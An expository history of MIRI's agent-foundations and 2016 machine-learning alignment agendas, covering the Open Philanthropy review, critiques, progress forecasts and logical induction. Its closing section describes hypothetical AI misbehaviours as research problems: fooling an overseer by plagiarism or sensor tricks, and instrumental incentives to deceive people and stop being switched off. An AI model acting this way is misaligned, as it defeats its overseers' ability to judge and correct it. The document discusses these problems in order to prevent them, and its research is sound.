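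In October 2018 Yudkowsky turned the argument into a dialogue, "The Rocket Alignment Problem". He imagines a world where people have aircraft and want to reach the Moon, but don't have Newtonian mechanics. A researcher there is working out how fast to fire a cannonball from a perfectly round, airless Earth so that it circles forever. Her critic objects that nobody plans to reach the Moon by cannon, and asks why she doesn't study the vehicles that fly highest today. She replies that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at the Moon even under simplified conditions, and that studying the cannonball is a way to find out what they are missing.

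The dialogue explains well why someone might study a machine that nobody will build. But readers already know that rockets obey a small set of laws, while the critics doubt that intelligence does. People who think current methods are nearly good enough will also find the cannonball example less persuasive.

### The Open Philanthropy review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI and set up an extensive review of its research. MIRI submitted five results that it considered among its best from the previous 18 months:

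- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, on getting a logical system to reason about its own proofs.
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy.
- *Inductive Coherence*, on giving probabilities to unproved mathematical claims while respecting the logical relations between them.
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, on learning statistical patterns among such claims. For example, a reasoner that has seen many digits of pi should think a distant digit is as likely to be 5 as 3.
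- An unpublished result on logical induction, which grew out of attempts to combine logical relations with statistical patterns.

All five pieces of work reviewed came under highly reliable agent design, and four were about logical uncertainty. The review therefore did not assess MIRI's work on corrigibility or value learning. The selection also favoured newer staff at the request of Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute.

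Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, reviewed the logical induction result, which MIRI had asked to keep confidential. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it was supposed to make AI safer.

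The external reviewers assessed the papers' arguments, novelty and difficulty, and whether they improved understanding of reasoning under deductive limits. The advisers answered two further, separate questions: how much progress the results made on MIRI's agenda, regardless of the agenda's merits, and how useful more research of this kind would be for addressing AI risk.

The advisers generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. Some thought solutions could help but would be hard to reach. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Most reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might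 produce in one to three years.

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the exception. It concerns a program that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe, and each new version must do the same for its successor. Gödel's theorem implies that the program can't prove that its own logic is sound. Fallenstein and Kumar built a tool that proves the required statements of trust for any chosen number of levels, but each extra level requires a stronger assumption about the existence of very large sets. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the external reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. The reviewer called the results an important milestone, but noted that nobody had yet applied them to real self-updating software.

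One adviser thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research because they expected future AI systems to rely on heuristics instead of proving theorems. The other adviser who reviewed it thought it was about as promising as other safety proposals, but expected developers to train systems to reason well and to establish their reliability by observation. This view contradicts the first premise, because people would trust a system after testing it, without knowing what ideal it approximates.

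Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, about 30% of what MIRI had spent in 2015, after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It had "strong reservations" about the research, but gave the money partly because it doubted its own assessment, credited MIRI's early work in making the alignment problem known, and saw value in having some researchers with unusual views. Another reason was that MIRI had begun work on machine learning. The grant therefore can't be read as an endorsement of the theory-first argument.

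Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had earlier expressed the importance framework as ratios, considered the graduate-student comparison quite unfair. He thought stating a problem precisely was much of the work, even when the solution turned out to be easy. Although he was not convinced by MIRI's agenda, he donated to MIRI that year, partly because other kinds of safety research were now growing quickly and seemed less short of money.

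The next review was more favourable. A sceptic on the EA Forum had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that it would not be more favourable, and later conceded. Open Philanthropy's total support by 2022 was also far larger than its first grant. But MIRI had started other programmes by then, so the total doesn't show how much Open Philanthropy valued this line of research.

### Soares's reply and his predictions

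Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, agreed with many of the criticisms. He thought that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that the two papers on logical uncertainty were interesting mainly in combination. MIRI used logic because it was the best available tool for describing claims such as "this program outputs 7". He answered the point about heuristics by arguing that if the ideal they approximate does not work, the heuristics probably won't work well either.

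He attributed most of the difference in priorities to two disagreements. Compared with the advisers, he thought it would be much harder to align a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and that basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of advanced AI came first. The theory-first argument depends on both beliefs. If nobody can influence which systems come first, a sound theory may be of no use to the people who build them.

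One adviser gave double Q-learning as an example of better research. Q-learning, a method by which a program learns how valuable its actions are, tends to overestimate their value, and double Q-learning corrects this. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile, but expected MIRI to add less there because the machine-learning community was already well placed to do it. In MIRI's autumn 2016 fundraiser, he made the same distinction about alignment as a whole. He wanted MIRI to help make the first general systems "alignable", and left it to the wider field to align them later. He wrote that the first step was not necessarily more important or more difficult than the second. He was choosing by comparative advantage, so the choice does not show that MIRI ranked reliability above value learning.

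Before the reviews came in, Soares had predicted their results. He gave percentage chances of each verdict, but warned that he had not thought about them very hard:

| Paper | External reviewers: bad / middling / good | Advisers, on AI risk: bad / middling / good |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive Coherence | 20 / 60 / 20 | 45 / 35 / 20 |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 35 / 57 / 8 | Similar to Inductive Coherence |
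| Optimal Predictors | 40 / 35 / 25 | Similar to Inductive Coherence |
| Proof-Producing Reflection | 25 / 65 / 10 | 55 / 30 / 15 |

Soares was broadly right that the reviewers would be lukewarm, but the external reviewer of the reflection paper gave it a kind of praise he had thought only 10% likely. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. One external reviewer found several gaps in the proofs of *Asymptotic Convergence*, but thought the main one could be repaired. Soares agreed that the proof was somewhat lax, and Jessica Taylor, a co-author, published clarifications.

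MIRI had also warned that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, poor reviews are only weak evidence against the research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers would dismiss 70% of valuable papers of this kind and 90% of worthless ones. Someone who gave a paper a 50% chance of being valuable should lower that to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9), or about 44%, after one dismissal. The warning itself gives no reason to think that the work is good.

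### Dewey's estimate of 10%

In his own assessment, published in 2017, Dewey agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were inadequate, that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, and that people might be unable to intervene after a certain point. He therefore largely accepted the third premise. But he doubted whether MIRI's theory would apply to the systems people actually built, and he thought other research might serve the same purpose.

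He thought there was about a 20% chance that highly reliable agent design, if it matured while little other alignment research took place, would significantly help people build aligned systems. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for other research. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a working AI system. He was struck that few AI researchers supported the work, even though some took a strong interest in corrigibility and value specification. He did not consider this lack of support decisive, because he believed MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy though few philosophers supported it.

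Dewey's preferred alternative, based largely on Christiano's ideas, was to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system would need to match human judgement only roughly, notice when it was in unfamiliar territory, and check with people before doing anything drastic. If this worked, people could have reason to trust a system without first writing down an ideal of reasoning, contrary to the first premise. Dewey also expected that a dangerous gap in theory would cause some informative failures in weaker systems first. He put about 75% on this kind of research being more promising than MIRI's, but admitted that his arguments were loose and that little work had been done on it.

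Soares replied that small early choices can do lasting damage. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that decision was still causing security holes decades later. But he thought a serious flaw in an advanced system was more likely to keep it from working, or to leave its builders aware that it was misaligned but unable to fix it in a reasonable time, than to lead to catastrophe. This makes the third premise easier to accept, since it requires only a flaw that takes too long to repair. It also partly supports Dewey's position, because builders who can see a failure can learn from it.

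Dewey had asked for precedents in which a complete theory guided engineers. Soares instead offered examples of useful concepts, Bayesian probability and Judea Pearl's theory of cause and effect, which machine-learning researchers use without running an ideal reasoner. These examples show that basic theory can help AI research, but not that a similar theory of logical uncertainty exists or would arrive in time.

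Dewey still wanted someone to fund the work. He thought that even a 10% chance was worth pursuing when other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it, and that MIRI was about the right size. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, in an August 2017 statement that a commenter quotes in *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, considered MIRI's research useful because it relied on assumptions that no other group was exploring. Both arguments support keeping a small theoretical programme in the field, but neither establishes that theory should come first.

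### Is intelligence like momentum or like fitness?

In September 2018 Richard Ngo questioned whether there is an ideal of reasoning to find. According to the wiki entry *Something like realism about rationality*, he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" for the view that intelligence resembles momentum more than evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum exactly, as mass times velocity, and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but no short formula gives an organism's fitness, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings.

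If intelligence is like fitness, a practical system may not be approximating any compact ideal. Ngo thought this more likely because human minds, animal minds and neural networks are all messy. An animal can thrive in a new environment without its fitness being easy to formalise, so people's ability to handle many problems their ancestors never faced need not mean that intelligence has a simple underlying principle.

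One reader answered with a story about early astronomers. One group insists that the planets move in circles, because a circle is the simplest shape, while another holds that nature is too complicated for any exact rule. The first group is wrong about the shape but right to look for a rule. In the same way, MIRI's theories might need drastic revision and still lead to the truth. The story shows that a search for laws can survive early errors, but like Yudkowsky's rocket analogy, it uses a case in which everyone now knows that the laws exist.

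Another reader doubted that this was the real disagreement, and suspected that rejecting "realism" outright would hardly change their view of MIRI-style research. They thought even a partial theory might clear up enough confusion to be useful. Ngo has since written that he changed his mind "dramatically" and now endorses something very close to the view he had criticised. He also thinks people should treat ethics and sociology much more like physics. When someone asked for a full explanation, he could only link to the closest thing he had written.

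### Developing theory alongside working systems

Soon after the agenda's release, readers raised a more practical objection in *MIRI's technical research agenda*, an online discussion of the document. One argued that safety and capability "must co-evolve", and that even a primitive prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Another comment gave the example of bridges and aircraft, whose engineers knew the basic physics but had to experiment because they could not predict from it alone how materials and air would behave. This objection accepts that theory matters but denies that it can come first. It also casts doubt on the first premise, since engineers learned which approximations to trust partly by building things.

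A defender of the agenda agreed that experiments were necessary both before and after the theory, but thought it imprudent to wait for a generally intelligent prototype, which nobody yet had. The defender also thought existing systems were too far from general intelligence for practical safety work on them to have a good chance of being relevant later.

A critic in the same discussion pointed out that the human mind is generally intelligent without an algorithm for naturalized induction or a rigorous account of counterfactuals. This is consistent with MIRI's second premise, that people can build capable systems without the theory. The defender worried that a system built by piling up heuristics would be much more likely to turn out unfriendly. The critic's better point was that human goals drift as people learn, so an agent that thinks as people do might be unable to keep its goals fixed.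 If so, an ideal agent with stable goals would be a poor guide to an agent like that.

Language models have weakened the case for studying idealised reasoning before running experiments. Researchers can now study general-purpose agents built from these models, so they no longer have to choose between pure theory and narrow programs. The models are also built with deep learning, and Open Philanthropy's advisers thought MIRI's theory was least likely to be useful if advanced AI were developed that way.

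Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI's motivations, which MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced, suggests a reply. She distinguished reasoning that designers understand from the reasoning it produces, which they do not understand. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, understood its search through possible moves and its training method, but they did not understand in the same way what the trained networks had learned. Designers understand even less of the reasoning in a language model. MIRI's supporters can argue that this makes an account of good reasoning more necessary, because people need a standard for judging what training has produced. Critics can answer that a theory of ideal agents describes this learned reasoning least well, and that people would learn more by examining and testing the networks.

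## Yearly forecasts and ratings of progress, 2015 to 2018

While critics disputed whether the 2014 agenda could pay off, MIRI kept its own record of how fast each part of it was moving. Soares forecast how much progress MIRI would make in each area in 2015, 2016 and 2017, and he and Scott Garrabrant later graded the results. Garrabrant took over the forecasts for 2018. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) puts all the numbers on one scale, where 1 is "limited" progress, 2 "weak-to-modest", 3 "modest", 4 "modest-to-strong" and 5 "sizable". In this table, the forecast comes before the arrow and the grade after it:

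| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 (forecast only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 | 2 |
| Error tolerance | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 |
| Value specification | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 1 |

MIRI generally graded an area by its most important results of the year, so one large result counted for more than many small ones. The grades included work nobody had written up yet, but left out work MIRI did not expect to publish soon.

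The ratings are also MIRI's assessments of its own work. In *I am Nate Soares AMA*, a public question session in June 2015, Soares called progress on the core problems "a very fuzzy metric", so he also counted papers, forum posts and outside collaborators. He published his 2016 forecasts in August of that year, when MIRI already had a sizable new result on logical uncertainty. He had made them earlier in the year, but outsiders can't tell how much he knew at the time. He planned to publish forecasts early in the year starting in 2017.

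For 2015, decision theory received a 3 for what Malo Bourgon (2016), in MIRI's review of that year, called "incremental advances". Andrew Critch proved that programs with limited computing power can cooperate in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma if they can read each other's code. Sam Eisenstat refuted two versions of a conjecture by Garrabrant about counterfactuals. Vingean reflection also received a 3, mainly for the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar that Open Philanthropy's external reviewer had praised.

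MIRI gave logical uncertainty a 5 in the same year. *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* contained the main advance behind that grade, but they had impressed the reviewers less. A high grade therefore reflects how far MIRI thought a result had advanced its own agenda, and outsiders could reasonably rank the same results differently.

MIRI said its 2018 forecasts roughly reflected how it planned to divide its researchers' attention and how optimistic it was about its current lines of work. Each number therefore combines planned effort with expected tractability, and doesn't measure how much the area matters. A forecast of 1 could mean that hardly anyone would work on an area, or that several people would and MIRI expected them to get stuck.

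### Totals, errors and the effect of merging areas

The next table combines the three graded years. The mean error is the average of grade minus forecast, so a positive number means an area did better than Soares expected. The last column ignores the direction of the errors.

| Area | Total progress | Total forecast | Mean error | Mean size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 12 | 10 | +0.67 | 0.67 |
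| Vingean reflection | 11 | 5 | +2.00 | 2.00 |
| Decision theory | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Error tolerance | 4 | 7 | −1.00 | 1.67 |
| Value specification | 4 | 5 | −0.33 | 0.33 |

The totals give only a rough ranking of the areas. Adding grades treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which MIRI never claimed. The top area also has an advantage because it combines two problems, and a big result on either can earn it a high grade.

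Soares forecast total progress better than he forecast where it would come from. His forecasts for 2015 add up to 13, and so do the grades. For 2016 both add up to 15, but Vingean reflection beat its forecast by 3, while error tolerance fell short by 2 and value specification by 1. In 2017 the grades add up to 12 against a forecast of 8, and Vingean reflection accounts for 3 of the 4 extra points.

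In 2018 MIRI put most of its work on Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification into a new category called robust delegation, and converted the old numbers to match. MIRI warned that this made its 2016 forecasts look more accurate than they were, because errors in opposite directions had cancelled out. The converted numbers show how:

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vingean reflection | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 |
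| Error tolerance | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| Value specification | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| Robust delegation (merged) | 3 → 3 | 3 → 4 | 1 → 4 |

Each merged number is the highest of the three it replaces. The 2016 forecast of 3 therefore comes from error tolerance and value specification, while the grade of 4 comes from Vingean reflection. As a result, three errors averaging 2 points become a single error of 1 point. The merger also removes the 2015 error. However, it makes the 2017 forecasts look worse, because Vingean reflection's error of 3 points is now the error for the whole category.

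Merging also hides which problems MIRI had made progress on. Robust delegation totals 11 over the three years, the same as Vingean reflection alone. A reader who saw only the new categories could easily think that MIRI had done well on corrigibility and value learning, which had the lowest grades of all.

### Logical induction

The 2016 forecast for Vingean reflection was off by 3 because of logical induction, a result in a different area. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Garrabrant developed it and published it in September 2016 with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor.

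In 2015 MIRI had developed one algorithm that respected logical relations between statements and another that learned patterns among them, but Malo Bourgon reported that the two approaches "seemed to preclude each other". Garrabrant found a way to do both at once by treating the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market:

1. A theorem prover works through the consequences of some axioms and adds to its list of proved statements every day. Given enough time, it proves everything that follows from the axioms.
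2. Each day the reasoner sets prices between $0 and $1 for shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is true, so the price serves as the reasoner's probability.
3. Traders are programs that look at the prices and decide what to buy and sell. They can follow any strategy that a computer can work out reasonably quickly and that responds smoothly to prices.
4. To value a trader's holdings, one considers every assignment of true and false that fits the proofs so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit.
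5. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no trader exploits its prices.

Suppose the reasoner prices "this program outputs 3" at 70 cents and "this program outputs 7" at 60 cents, although the prover has already shown that they can't both be true. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.30. It will owe at most $1, so it gains at least 30 cents whatever the program does. The criterion allows a single mistake like this because the gain is limited. But if the reasoner kept mispricing new pairs this way forever, the trader's gains would have no limit. The reasoner's prices for such pairs must therefore eventually add up to roughly $1 or less.

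The same rule makes the reasoner learn from patterns. Suppose it always prices a share in "this digit of pi is an 8" at 20 cents when it can't yet compute the digit, and a tenth of the digits are 8s. A trader that sells these shares collects 20 cents each time and pays out 10 cents on average. If the trader waits for each bet to settle before making the next, its possible losses stay limited while its gains keep growing. The reasoner therefore has to move its price towards 10 cents, unless some fast program can find a better pattern in the digits.

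Garrabrant and his co-authors also proved that a program can meet the criterion. Each day their algorithm pools the strategies of a growing list of traders, caps what each can lose, and looks for prices at which the pool can make almost no profit. It can raise the price of a share that the pool would buy and lower the price of one that the pool would sell. A buyer can't profit at $1, because a share never pays more than that, and a seller can't profit at $0. Since the traders respond smoothly to prices, suitable prices always exist. The daily profit that the algorithm allows shrinks so quickly that the total never exceeds a fixed amount. Every trader eventually joins the pool, so none can exploit the market.

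The criterion guarantees that the price of each statement converges, to $1 if the axioms prove it and to $0 if they refute it. It also guarantees that if a fast program writes out one provable statement a day, the reasoner learns to give each new statement a probability close to 1 on the day it appears, even if the proof would take far longer.

The important guarantee for Vingean reflection is a kind of self-trust. A logical inductor believes roughly that if its future self is confident in a claim, the claim is probably true, as Benson-Tilsen explained in MIRI's question session of October 2016. By Löb's theorem, a consistent reasoner can't believe that everything its future self will prove is true. The inductor's weaker belief avoids this problem because it concerns confidence instead of proof.

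Most of these guarantees concern long-run behavior and put no useful limit on how many mistakes the reasoner makes by a given date. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. Logical induction is a theory of belief only. It doesn't specify what an agent should want, or what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, so the problem of logical counterfactuals remains open. Soares said in the same session that it was "only one step" and "not a tool for aligning AI systems on the object level".

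MIRI's grade of 5 for 2016 rests mainly on the logical induction result. In its review of 2016 (2017), MIRI called it possibly the institute's most significant technical result to date. Outside opinion was harder to judge. MIRI reported that Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, considered the paper important. But in the EA Forum discussion *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?*, a sceptic noted that the bloggers who praised it were former staff or already close to MIRI.

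### How one result changed the standing of other areas

In MIRI's strategy update of August 2016, Soares called Vingean reflection a lower priority for the year. He had seen no major theoretical breakthrough in the area since late 2012 and doubted that much easy progress was possible until work on logical uncertainty or decision theory advanced. Benya and Kaya Fallenstein still studied it "occasionally". Logical induction then solved a number of problems about how an agent can trust its successors, and the area received a progress rating of 4.

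Soares was therefore right that Vingean reflection depended on progress elsewhere, but he didn't expect that progress to help so soon. The low forecast came from a judgement about tractability, which one discovery overturned within the year without changing the problem's importance.

MIRI took the effect on Vingean reflection as some evidence that logical uncertainty is "relatively central" to puzzles about the foundations of intelligence. A problem matters more than its own grade shows if solving it helps to solve several others. Calling logical uncertainty central therefore comes closer to a judgement of importance than anything in the forecasts, although it concerns the theory of intelligence and not how much harm an unsolved problem would do.

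The following year's forecast and grade for logical uncertainty and naturalized induction were both 2. A fall from 5 would be expected after a breakthrough, as researchers work out its consequences, and does not indicate a loss of interest.

### More priority for error tolerance and value specification, but little progress

Error tolerance and value specification both received a progress rating of 1 in 2015, for different reasons. Malo Bourgon wrote that value learning and related problems had been "low-priority", so MIRI expected and made little progress on them. Corrigibility, the main problem under error tolerance, had been "a mid-level priority". MIRI spent some effort on better models of corrigible agents and expected modest progress, but fixed only minor defects.

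The label "low-priority" also seems at odds with Soares's statement in June 2015 that MIRI was splitting its time between reliability, correction and value learning. Both can be true if the split was very uneven, but someone who read only Soares's statement would have overestimated the effort going into value learning.

In 2016 MIRI planned to devote about half of its research effort to a new machine-learning programme under Taylor, which concentrated on error tolerance and value specification. MIRI now called these topics "much higher priorities", named five people to work on them and forecast a progress rating of 3 for each. Error tolerance again received a 1, and value specification received a 2. Vingean reflection, which MIRI had deliberately set aside, received a higher rating than either.

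One possible explanation is that the problems were harder than MIRI had thought, as Malo Bourgon suggested about corrigibility after the first disappointing year. He also suggested that corrigibility might depend on logical uncertainty, because a corrigible system may need to model its operators as unsure of what their own preferences imply. If so, work on logical uncertainty was also indirect work on corrigibility. Error tolerance rose to a 2 in 2017, after logical induction, but a one-point rise on such a rough scale is weak evidence for this link.

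Another possible explanation is that MIRI had the wrong people, or too few. It looked for researchers who could turn vague philosophical questions into mathematics, a skill that suited logical uncertainty very well. In October 2016 its two incoming research fellows were both going to concentrate on agent foundations, and MIRI hoped its next hires would work on machine learning. It had also won a $75,000 grant for a corrigibility project with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but cancelled the project because it couldn't fill the postdoctoral position in time. The cancellation had nothing to do with how hard corrigibility is or how much MIRI cared about it. But a simple shortage of staff is a less convincing explanation, because MIRI named five people for the programme and only six for logical uncertainty, naturalized induction and decision theory together.

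Logical induction may also have drawn effort away from the new programme. Taylor, who led the programme, co-wrote the logical induction paper, and Critch, another co-author, gave talks about it at several universities. MIRI said it did less research than planned in mid-to-late 2016, partly because it was writing up results and proposals. Soares later thought the institute had spent too long writing up both logical induction and the machine-learning agenda. The lost time probably hurt the new programme most, because work on logical uncertainty had produced its large result by August.

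This explains part of the shortfall in 2016, but not why error tolerance also fell 2 points short of its forecast in 2015, before logical induction existed. The difficulty of the problem is consistent with the results in both years, perhaps together with the early state of the subject, which MIRI described as "still very preliminary". The scale rewards single large results, which researchers are unlikely to produce while they are still looking for the right way to state a problem. There is less evidence about value specification, because MIRI had given it higher priority for only one year and the programme had barely started.

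For 2017, Soares lowered his forecasts for both areas from 3 to 1. The numbers alone don't show whether MIRI planned to put fewer people on these areas or had come to expect less from those people.

### Soares's five open problems

In the 2015 question session Soares also named five big open problems, and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. He repeated the list in MIRI's 2016 session:

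- reasoning well about logical uncertainty, at least in the long run;
- identifying the best available decision, given a model of the world and a utility function;
- learning about an environment from inside it;
- identifying what an agent's goals refer to in a realistic model of the world;
- reasoning about the behaviour of smarter reasoners.

Soares counted logical induction as serious progress on two of the five, "maybe three". Judging by the 2016 grades, the two were probably logical uncertainty and reasoning about smarter agents. He added that he would have lost confidence in MIRI's approach without a result of this calibre within five years, and that in 2015 this had seemed a real possibility.

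All five problems belong to what Soares and Fallenstein call highly reliable agent design. The list omits corrigibility and the problem of learning what people value. The fourth problem, ontology identification, concerns goals but takes the goal as given. MIRI awarded itself 40 points from 2015 to 2017, 32 of them for areas on the list and 8 for the two missing areas.

The omission follows from how MIRI looked for problems, which was to assume plenty of computing power and a very simple goal. Assuming a simple goal excludes the difficulty of specifying human values from the search. Soares's most ambitious hope for the five years was similar, a theory of how to build a beneficial AI by brute force with unlimited computing power. Even so, Soares said in the 2015 session that building an aligned AI would require meeting all three of the agenda's challenges.

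Soares repeated the list in October 2016 and said that MIRI's priorities were "largely unchanged". But MIRI was by then dividing its research time between the 2014 agenda and Taylor's programme, which concentrated on the two areas missing from his list. He explained the new programme as a natural result of hiring researchers with their own views of the problem, not as a change of strategy. The list therefore describes the priorities of Soares and the 2014 agenda better than how MIRI used its research time.

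## The 2016 machine-learning agenda

Jessica Taylor's new programme mainly covered error tolerance and value specification, the two areas missing from Soares's list. MIRI announced in May 2016 that half its team (Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch) would spend most of their time on it for at least a year. That summer the three of them and Yudkowsky set out eight problems in "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems". MIRI planned to split its research time about equally between this agenda and the 2014 one.

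MIRI gave the 2014 agenda its new name, "Agent Foundations", on the same occasion, since the old title would have fitted either document.

### A nearer and more familiar kind of AI

MIRI meant the 2014 agenda to help whenever smarter-than-human AI arrived and whatever methods produced it. The success of deep learning suggested a narrower question. What if methods much like those of 2016 are enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at reasoning across many domains? Taylor gave three assumptions behind the new agenda in a talk that year, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*:

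- Future AI systems will probably look like more powerful versions of current machine-learning systems.
- AGI will probably arrive relatively soon, for example within a couple of decades.
- Building task-directed AGI is a good idea, and researchers can already make progress on how to do it.

A task-directed system pursues a fairly concrete objective, such as building a million houses or curing cancer, and people help it clarify the goal and check its plans. A more ambitious system would work out what people value and act on that. Taylor hoped that task-directed systems would be enough to prevent global catastrophes, after which people could build more ambitious ones under less time pressure. Designers can specify human values less completely for a task-directed system. For a house-building system, they have to convey what counts as a good house and what the system must not damage, but not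 the whole of human ethics.

Taylor wasn't confident that all three assumptions were true, but she noted that people could reject some of them and still support the work. Someone who expects AGI to differ from current machine learning might think the machine-learning parts are easier to study now and unlikely to become irrelevant. Someone who expects AGI to take a long time might still focus on the possibility that it arrives soon, because that case is more urgent.

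Despite the shorter deadline, Taylor and colleagues ruled out any solution that works only because a system doesn't know some fact or can't think of some strategy, since a more capable system would learn the fact or find the strategy. They also wanted unusually strict guarantees, such as a guarantee that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period.

### Three problems that reduce autonomy

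MIRI sorted the eight problems by whether a solution would make the system rely more on people. Three of them would.

Inductive ambiguity identification restates, for machine learning, the 2014 problem of detecting gaps in the training examples. Taylor and colleagues illustrate it with a parable about a neural network that the US army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In the story, all the Soviet tanks were photographed on sunny days and all the American tanks on cloudy days, so the network had learned to measure brightness. A better classifier would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks under cloud, and would alert a human.

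An existing method called "knows what it knows" learning does this by keeping every hypothesis that still fits the evidence. Suppose one hypothesis sorts pictures by brightness and another by type of tank. They disagree about a picture of an American tank in sunshine, so the program asks a person to label it. Under certain conditions, including that one of its hypotheses is correct, the program asks only a limited number of questions and makes no critical errors. But efficient versions were known only for simple sets of hypotheses, which don't include neural networks.

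Robust human imitation gives a system the goal of doing what a trusted person would have done. For example, designers can train a system to draw the kind of picture a person would draw by training it against a second system that tries to tell its pictures from a person's. If the second system is less capable than the first, the first can alter its pictures in very unhuman ways that are too subtle for the second to detect. Imitation can also be harder than the task being imitated. To imitate an engineer who is designing a new type of jet engine, a system might have to learn a detailed model of the engineer's psychology, which could be much harder than learning to design the engine.

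Informed oversight is the problem of training a system to act in ways that its overseer can judge accurately. A system rewarded for writing novels might reword an existing one. Even an overseer cleverer than the system can miss this, because the system needs only one source to copy, while the overseer may have to search through all of them. Paul Christiano suggested that the system should also produce a report, which in this case could list the works it drew on. Nobody knew what such reports should contain in general, since designers can't foresee every way of cheating.

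MIRI thought having a system ask about ambiguous cases was probably too mild a restriction on its own, and strict imitation of humans would probably be too inefficient. Informed oversight was a more moderate way of keeping people involved.

### Five problems that keep it

People can't supervise everything, so the other five problems concern systems that act largely on their own.

Generalizable environmental goals are goals about the world instead of about sensor readings. Suppose a robot has to put a sandwich in a room, and its designers train it with a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when food appears. A printed picture, a rock of the right weight and a deceived person would produce the same readings. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the robot could compare situations by what they imply about later observations. Moving the camera, for example, would distinguish a real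 sandwich from a picture of one. This fails if the robot connects its sensors to a virtual world where there appears to be a sandwich whatever the robot does next. They tentatively suggest that the robot also consider what it could have observed earlier, because before it entered the virtual world it could have seen that there was no sandwich.

Conservative concepts exclude odd cases that technically satisfy a goal. A system that has learned from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects might make extremely tiny screwdrivers because they are cheaper. The simplest concept that fits the examples would allow this. The narrowest would allow only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the examples, so the system could never make a new one. MIRI uses the example of a cooking robot that finds the fridge understocked to distinguish conservative concepts from ambiguity identification. A robot that identifies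 ambiguity would ask whether the cat is food, while one with conservative concepts would assume that it isn't.

Impact measures penalise a system for side effects, such as taking materials from the neighbours' houses to build a house for a homeless family. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed comparing a few important features of the world with what they would be if the system did nothing. But moving into the new house would change the family's life, so the system might reduce its penalty by building the house and then keeping the family out.

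Averting instrumental incentives means removing the reasons that almost any goal gives an agent to gather resources, deceive people or stay switched on. In Taylor's example, a robot that simply makes a sandwich has a 99.9% chance of success, but it could raise that to 99.9999% by preventing anyone from switching it off. Earlier work had dealt with particular incentives, such as the incentive to interfere with a shutdown button. Taylor and colleagues hoped for a general method that would also cover incentives nobody had foreseen.

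The remaining problem, mild optimization, is how to make a system achieve its goal well enough and then stop looking for better plans. Setting a threshold is not enough. If a capable system has to be 99.9% sure of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would meet the threshold.

### The quantilizer

Taylor had already proposed a partial answer, the quantilizer, in a paper that MIRI announced in November 2015. A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution, which is a way of choosing actions at random that does little harm on average. It also needs a fraction q between 0 and 1. To choose an action, it takes three steps:

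1. It ranks the possible actions by how likely they are to achieve the goal.
2. It keeps the best ones, down to the point where they make up a fraction q of the trusted distribution's probability.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to its trusted probability.

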